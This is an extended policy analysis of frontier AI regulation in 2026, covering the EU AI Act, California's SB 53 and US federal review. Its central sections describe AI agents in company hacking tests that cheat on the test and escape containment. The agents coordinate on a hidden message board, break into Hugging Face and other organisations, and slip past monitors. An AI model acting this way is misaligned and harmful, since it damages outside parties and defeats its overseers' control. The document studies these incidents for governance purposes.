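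This could count as a success for transparency by the California report's standard. Disclosure was meant to lead to better-informed rules, and a company that had supported disclosure now says the evidence justifies binding rules. SB 53 was not designed to stop releases, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to do so.

But most of the evidence that changed the debate didn't come from SB 53. Anthropic found Mythos's abilities in its own tests, and it had been publishing test results for years before any law required it. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 didn't require it to, and the state learned the larger number of incidents through an investigation. Officials may have learned a lot from the confidential summaries, and the risk of a fine may have made public reports more honest. On the public record, though, disclosure has provided strong evidence for further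 rules, but little of that evidence came from compulsory disclosure.

The approach also assumes that legislators will act on the evidence in time. Amodei worries that even the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. By early December, six months after the essay, neither California nor Congress had enacted a law allowing the government to block a dangerous model. Moses notes that a new California law usually takes effect the following January, and that the federal government would oppose binding requirements.

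Anthropic has a commercial interest in the essay's proposal. It already runs many of the tests that would become compulsory, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost competitors that don't, and official approval could reassure its customers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage. The charge is hard to dismiss entirely, but a power to block releases would also threaten Anthropic, which depends on selling some of the most capable models.

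Critics on the other side doubt that the company wants a strong rule. They point to its draft federal bill, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill before Congress. This criticism is more useful because people can compare the text of a bill with the promises in an essay.

Even the essay's version would give the government a veto only over deployment, which would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face because that happened during testing. The essay's security standards mainly address the theft of a model's weights, which is a different problem from keeping a model inside its test environment.

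## The European Union's AI Act: rules in advance and the time they took

California's transparency law took effect 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed the stronger bill. The European Union took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to being able to enforce it against developers of frontier models, and some of the Act's main duties still don't apply. But the Act requires more than California's law, and its regulator has stronger powers. The Act is probably the most ambitious attempt to set rules for AI in advance, so it is a good test of how such rules fare when they take years to apply.

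### Rules for uses and rules for models

The older part of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly in unrelated settings. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and safety components in products such as lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system meets the requirements.

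These duties resemble the licence that Malgieri and Pasquale proposed, except that most systems don't need an authority's approval. Companies generally assess their own systems for the uses on the Act's own list. Of these, only biometric uses, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's usual procedure, which may include an outside check.

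The July amendment also added a prohibition on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators wrote the ban after "nudification" apps had spread, so it is another advance rule that began as a response to harm. It covers selling and using such systems, but its preamble says it should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical abilities, so even the Act's strictest tool is not an upstream constraint.

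The newer part of the Act covers general-purpose models. Every developer that sells one in the EU must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for models whose weights are public. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these systemic risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

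A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

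A company that follows the code isn't legally presumed to have obeyed the Act, though it may rely on a code that the regulators have judged adequate. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report before releasing the model. In this respect the rules for frontier models are closer to SB 53 than to drug approval. The main difference from SB 53 is that the Commission can afterwards demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it.

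### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The member states' governments added general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament added more detailed duties the following June. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models as late as November 2023, preferring codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal in December.

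The table shows these steps, the amended dates, and the original schedule in the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | Member states add general-purpose AI to their version | 20 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its version | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 32 |
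| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply | 46 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the listed uses (originally August 2026) | 80 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 88 |

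The 2021 draft is good evidence for the view that early rules address the wrong risks, since it left out the kind of AI that became most important within two years. But the list of systemic risks has proved relevant. By the end of 2023, legislators had agreed to cover cyberattacks and loss of control, and OpenAI's agents combined the two in 2026.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the power to enforce them. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the Commission wanted to examine it but could only ask for access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, after the EU had been asking for months. The approaching deadline may have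 helped persuade the company.

The high-risk duties were postponed for a different reason. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards that would turn requirements such as "accuracy" into something they could test, but the standards were late. Many countries had also not set up authorities to supervise compliance. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the timing as "at the very last minute".

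Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for work that slower competitors could put off for 16 months. Estimates of compliance spending tend to leave out this cost of advance rules. If companies expect deadlines to move, sensible ones will wait, and the next deadline will be harder to keep.

### How far AI moves during the delay

One way to measure the regulatory lag is to ask how much AI improves while a law is on its way. If some ability doubles every *d* months and the law takes *L* months, the systems it first governs will be more capable, on that measure, by a factor of

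> 2^(L/d)

The evaluator METR publishes the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, citing The Information. The other doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

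| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 64 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 7 times | about 1,000 times |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 18 times | about 30,000 times |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 71 times | about 3.9 million times |
| 3.6 months (latest) | 32 times | about 225,000 times |

The European Union's AI Act took 64 months to go from proposal to the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Most measures in one draft US bill would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed such a bill when AI agents could do work that takes a person a week, its duties would begin when agents could do work that takes a person about seven months.

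The figure of 225,000 is almost certainly too high, because it applies the recent pace to the whole period. METR's data allow a rough check. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three months before Parliament adopted its version of the Act, and that release had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week is nearly 700 times as long as 3.5 minutes, although METR used different sets of tasks for the two models.

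The starting date is also debatable, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The member states added them in December 2022. Counting from then, the lag is 44 months and the latest doubling time gives a factor of about 4,800, which is still very large but only a fiftieth of the first figure.

Long lags also magnify small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if 3.6 months is wrong by 10% in either direction, the factor for 64 months could be anywhere from 73,000 to 880,000, while the factor for 18 months stays between 23 and 47. The formula is useful for comparing short delays, but for a delay of five years it mostly shows that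 nobody could have planned for the systems the law would apply to.

A longer time horizon also does not measure general ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier work. The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

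Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds the gap is growing. If Naam is right, ordinary research is changing more slowly than the table suggests. Hacking may be closer to METR's measure, because an agent can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

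The formula measures how much AI has changed, but its biggest limitation is that it doesn't measure how much that change damages a rule. An agent that can do tasks 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous. It may become dangerous suddenly, when it can complete an entire cyberattack without help. A ban on social scoring also doesn't become obsolete when agents can write longer programs.

### Whether general rules age more slowly

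Defenders of early legislation can reply that a good law leaves out details that go out of date. The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying which tests to run. Experts can revise the Code of Practice without a new law. The Commission can also change some technical details through a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months and at most within six. At the latest pace, agents' time horizon would grow about threefold in six months and about fivefold in the eight months the EU needed to amend the Act itself.

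The compute threshold is the clearest example of a detail that will become outdated. As developers spend more on training, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, and it misses capable models that need less computing because training methods have improved. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold by using about 4% as much computing.

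The Act has several ways to deal with this. The Commission can move the threshold by delegated act, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. These powers help only if the Commission notices the problem and acts, but they make the threshold much less rigid than it looks. A poorly placed threshold also matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leading models are well above it.

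The delay to the high-risk duties is a reason for caution about the rest of the argument. Those duties are also worded generally, so companies needed standards before they could follow them, and the slow work moved from the legislature to the standards bodies. The Code of Practice took less than a year to draft, probably because it covers a few companies that already had safety frameworks. It also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as SB 53 does.

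The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space where regulators continually experiment and learn, and this flexibility makes its rules less stable.

### The exemption for research and testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer sells it or puts it into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it is unclear how these provisions apply when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

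Some lawyers say that the exemption covers such a test, since the developer was working on an unreleased model in an environment it believed was closed. One answer is that the test became real-world testing as soon as the agent reached another organisation's systems. This makes practical sense, but an accidental escape is hard to fit into the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data.

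The Commission may have a better argument based on the duties that apply to models already on the market. A developer has to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines count from the start of the main training run. An escape during testing could then be evidence that the developer's risk management was inadequate. This argument is strongest if the model that escaped was on the market or later reached it. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found in its technical report that a model used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

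The Act's flexible parts can't settle this. The Commission has no power to narrow the exemption by delegated act, and a voluntary code can't extend the law to activities it excludes. The July amendment rewrote two other paragraphs of the same article but didn't change the exemption. Member states had given the amendment final approval on 29 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The reply about general rules therefore works fairly well for the compute threshold but fails for the exemption, where the problem is the stage at which the law begins to apply.

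### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The talks concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October.

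Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described its first requests without naming the companies. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, about evaluation by outsiders, and about how the companies monitor the use of their models. The first two topics concern what happens inside a company before release, so the Commission is asking about activities that the exemption may protect.

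On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

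Even if the investigations open in December, they will begin about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is longer than the latest doubling time. The AI Office is also small for the job. In spring 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. The FAA's certification service is about nine times as large, and it still delegates much of its work to manufacturers.

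The Commission can impose a fine that would matter to a large company, up to 3% of a developer's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to answer questions or blocking an evaluation, so it may be able to punish a lack of cooperation more easily than the escape. Its power to take a model off the market is of little use if the developer never released the model.

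## OpenAI's agents in 2026: harm before any release

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still training and testing broke into other organisations' systems. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a power to block releases would not have covered it. The EU's AI Act may exempt this kind of research, and California did not require a report.

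### From the first note to the public disclosure

Most of what outsiders know about the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack largely to agents that were cheating on a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and they looked for answers on outside websites. They shared what they found on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep their runs separate. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

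Nobody directed the attack, and the agents gained nothing from it. Most of them already had the right answer but believed, from material they had found online, that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The dates below come from that account and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
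| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and some of the message-board activity |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
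| 4–5 July | Heavy activity crashed an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
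| 19 July | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |

OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first observation to understand what its agents were doing, and then one day to tell the public. A law that only sped up disclosure would have saved at most that one day.

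On 27 June the monitoring worked, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof inside the company, much as the 1938 law did for American drug makers. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that staff had been unsure who could. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want outsiders to see this power being used, because they regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

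The attack was also larger than the first reports suggested. METR's investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had a right to remove material from the investigators' report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces their statement that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

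### The incidents that came out later

OpenAI was much slower to disclose some other incidents. In early September, outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents had reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

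A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported on more affected sites. At Vanderbilt University, agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so had written their queries about crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, a long delay for a public body that holds health data. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

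Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. California alleged in a lawsuit a month later that there had been many more. OpenAI found some incidents through its own search. Its review of the Hugging Face attack had already turned up further escapes in July, according to a Reuters report described in CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*.

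Outsiders can find an edited wiki page, but they can't search a developer's records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may not check its own records either unless something external prompts it to. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had found three incidents by the next day, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

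These incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. In the most damaging case, a model got into a real company's database with several hundred rows of data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, the model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

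The earliest of these dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. In August, staff assembling records for METR found a fourth incident, from January, in runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

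Anthropic's own staff and models did this review, and it shows how much can depend on a full search. The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, and four of those six were from a single incident. If an outside auditor had instead read a random 20% of the runs, the share of readings that engineering colleges repeated in Gujarat, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been about 74% (1 − 0.8^6). The chance of finding all three incidents would have been only about 2%.

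Anthropic also had to correct its interpretation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. A short legal deadline would produce more reports like the July one, so the law would also need to require companies to update them.

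### What each kind of rule could have changed

The table applies six instruments to the Hugging Face attack.

| Instrument | Did it apply? | When would it have acted? | What could it have changed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published framework | Yes, under California's law | Before the tests | Little, unless OpenAI had promised to monitor these tests and stop them after an alert |
| Incident report | No, according to California | After discovery | It could have warned officials and other companies |
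| Annual audit | No legal duty; Illinois will require one from 2028 | On a date unrelated to the danger | It might have found the unmonitored tests |
| Review before release | Not to the main model | Never, for a model that stays inside | Nothing directly |
| Review before internal deployment | No legal duty | Before staff used the model, or before testing if the law said so | It could have required monitoring and better isolation, but only if it covered testing |
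| Limits on training | None in force in the United States | Before or during training | They could have required the same precautions from the start |

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that none of the American transparency laws passed so far would cover these events. If the laws defined an incident more broadly, the deadline would still affect whether a report was due before the break-in. If California's 15-day deadline had run from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June. For a report to prevent the break-in, OpenAI would also have had to recognise the alert as reportable, and an official would have needed the power to act on it.

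An annual audit held on a random day of the year would have had about a one in eight chance of falling between 26 May, when an internal team first noticed something, and 11 July. To find the problem, the auditor would also have had to look at internal tests and talk to that team.

A more basic problem is that review before release depends on tests like these. Developers run them without the usual safeguards so they can measure what a model can do. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in its regular pre-release tests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A law that requires more testing before release could therefore cause more accidents unless it also sets rules for the tests. Review before release might still have helped indirectly by making OpenAI examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less active in the attack and which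 the company did release.

If lawmakers required a review before internal deployment, they would have to define deployment carefully. OpenAI was still training and evaluating the main model at the time of the attack, so a rule that took effect when staff began using it for their daily work would not yet have applied. California's provisions on extensive internal use might not have applied either. The restart on 7 July was a better time to intervene, since a reviewer with the power to refuse it could have acted four days before the break-in.

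The reviewer might not have refused. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the leaders of its incident response didn't know the message board existed. An outsider who relied on their account would have been in much the same position as the FAA when it relied on Boeing's description of MCAS.

Limits on training could cap a model's size or set conditions on how a company trains and tests it. The main model here was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so a cap low enough to exclude the main model would probably have excluded GPT-5.6 Sol too.

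Conditions look more promising. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get.

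These figures probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked, since OpenAI calculated them after it knew what to look for. One set of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Isolation alone would not have been a reliable condition either, because an inspector might well have approved OpenAI's test environment, which the company had tested and validated.

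Even so, a rule could have been useful without anyone foreseeing message boards. It could have required a company to watch any test of dangerous abilities while it runs, and to stop the test when something happens that the company can't explain. The containment rules of 1976 were similar in that they didn't require biologists to know which experiment would go wrong. In this case, the argument for acting in advance is good, though it supports conditions on risky work much better than a ban.

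### The case that reacting was enough

The same events can also be seen as evidence that a reactive system works. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, and nobody was injured. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. The disclosure led a competitor to search its own records within two days, faster than airlines learned from one another's near misses in the 1970s.

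Both companies also changed how they work. OpenAI paused part of its training and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. No law required these changes, and the companies, which know their own systems, may have chosen better precautions than a legislature would have.

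Some of the success was luck. The alert of 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection, although one of its server names had already turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. It also helped that Hugging Face is a technology company that was able to detect an intrusion, since the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked did not detect those attacks.

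In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises the brief. The panel concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and instead of making recommendations it offers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting even if one opposes stricter rules.

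*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, presents two possible lessons. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic security and that safeguards are falling behind. The second, which the panel considers graver, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Companies can fix the weaknesses as they find them if only the first lesson holds. If the second is right, later agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them, and a company might not get another warning this mild.

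There is evidence for both auditing AI and constraining its development in advance. Companies have strengthened their test environments, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI's records describe an agent that reasoned that it should not harm outside systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part.

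To test whether its newer models behave better, Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. For two later models the figure was roughly 30%, a large improvement within months that the company thinks probably came from changes in training. But the later models were still this harmful after Anthropic knew what the problem was. The company's regular checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and it cites the difficulty of such checks as one reason for supporting slower development.

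## The United States: government review before an AI model is released

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but the executive branch had begun to review them. In June President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Ten days later the government made Anthropic suspend access to a model that was already on sale. Three bills in Congress would give the review a legal basis.

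### What the June order allows

The Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. This changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). In late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed the ceremony. It issued a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

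*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to qualify. Hacking is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reviewed if its hacking ability was below the threshold. California's SB 53 covers both hacking and biological weapons.

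A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while the model is still in development. If the government says it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may get the model later still.

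The review is mainly meant to give defenders a head start. Before criminals get access to a model, officials can find out what it can break into. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. But officials can't use the order to refuse a release, because it expressly rules out a compulsory licence or permit. The developer may release the model after 30 days even if the review has produced no result or an alarming one. The 1938 drug law also let a product go on sale when the review period ended, but it at least allowed the FDA to object.

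The review depends on a planned release, so it would probably not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The order did not change the government's other legal powers, and officials soon used export control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, officials ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

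CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

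The reason for the directive is known only from Anthropic's side. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the officials' letter gave no specific details, but that the company understood they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which the company says other public models could find without a jailbreak.

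The government may have had information that it didn't share. Even so, Anthropic argues persuasively that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The comparison with other public models is a weaker defence, because those models might also be too dangerous.

Review before release had not prevented the dispute. US and British government testers and private organisations had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Either the testers missed this technique or the officials behind the directive took it more seriously than the testers did. A disagreement before launch would have been much less disruptive, because by 12 June Anthropic had, by its own account, deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

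The directive was one of the fastest and most forceful interventions in frontier AI so far, and it was an ex post rule with almost no visible procedure. Anthropic complied but objected that the government should block unsafe models only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has since released newer models, so the government did not permanently shut it out of the market.

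### How voluntary the review is in practice

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day, so developers could learn the terms while the public had little basis for judging how good the tests were.

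By December the review seems to have become less voluntary than the order suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. They don't describe any individual review, but after what happened to Fable 5, a developer would have reason to hesitate before releasing a model over the government's objections. The government can influence a release without a licensing law if companies believe that it can withdraw a model within hours.

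This makes the order hard to classify. It provides for a pre-release review without a veto, but in practice officials may have a veto whose limits nobody outside the process can see. Companies can't look up what would get a model blocked, and neither can citizens who think the government approves too much.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

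The July version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's, and also counted later modifications. It placed heavier duties on developers that had spent the most on AI over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Spending is a better guide than California's revenue test in one respect, because a well-funded laboratory with no products has little revenue but may still train a dangerous model.

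The bill's sponsors wrote it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during development, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

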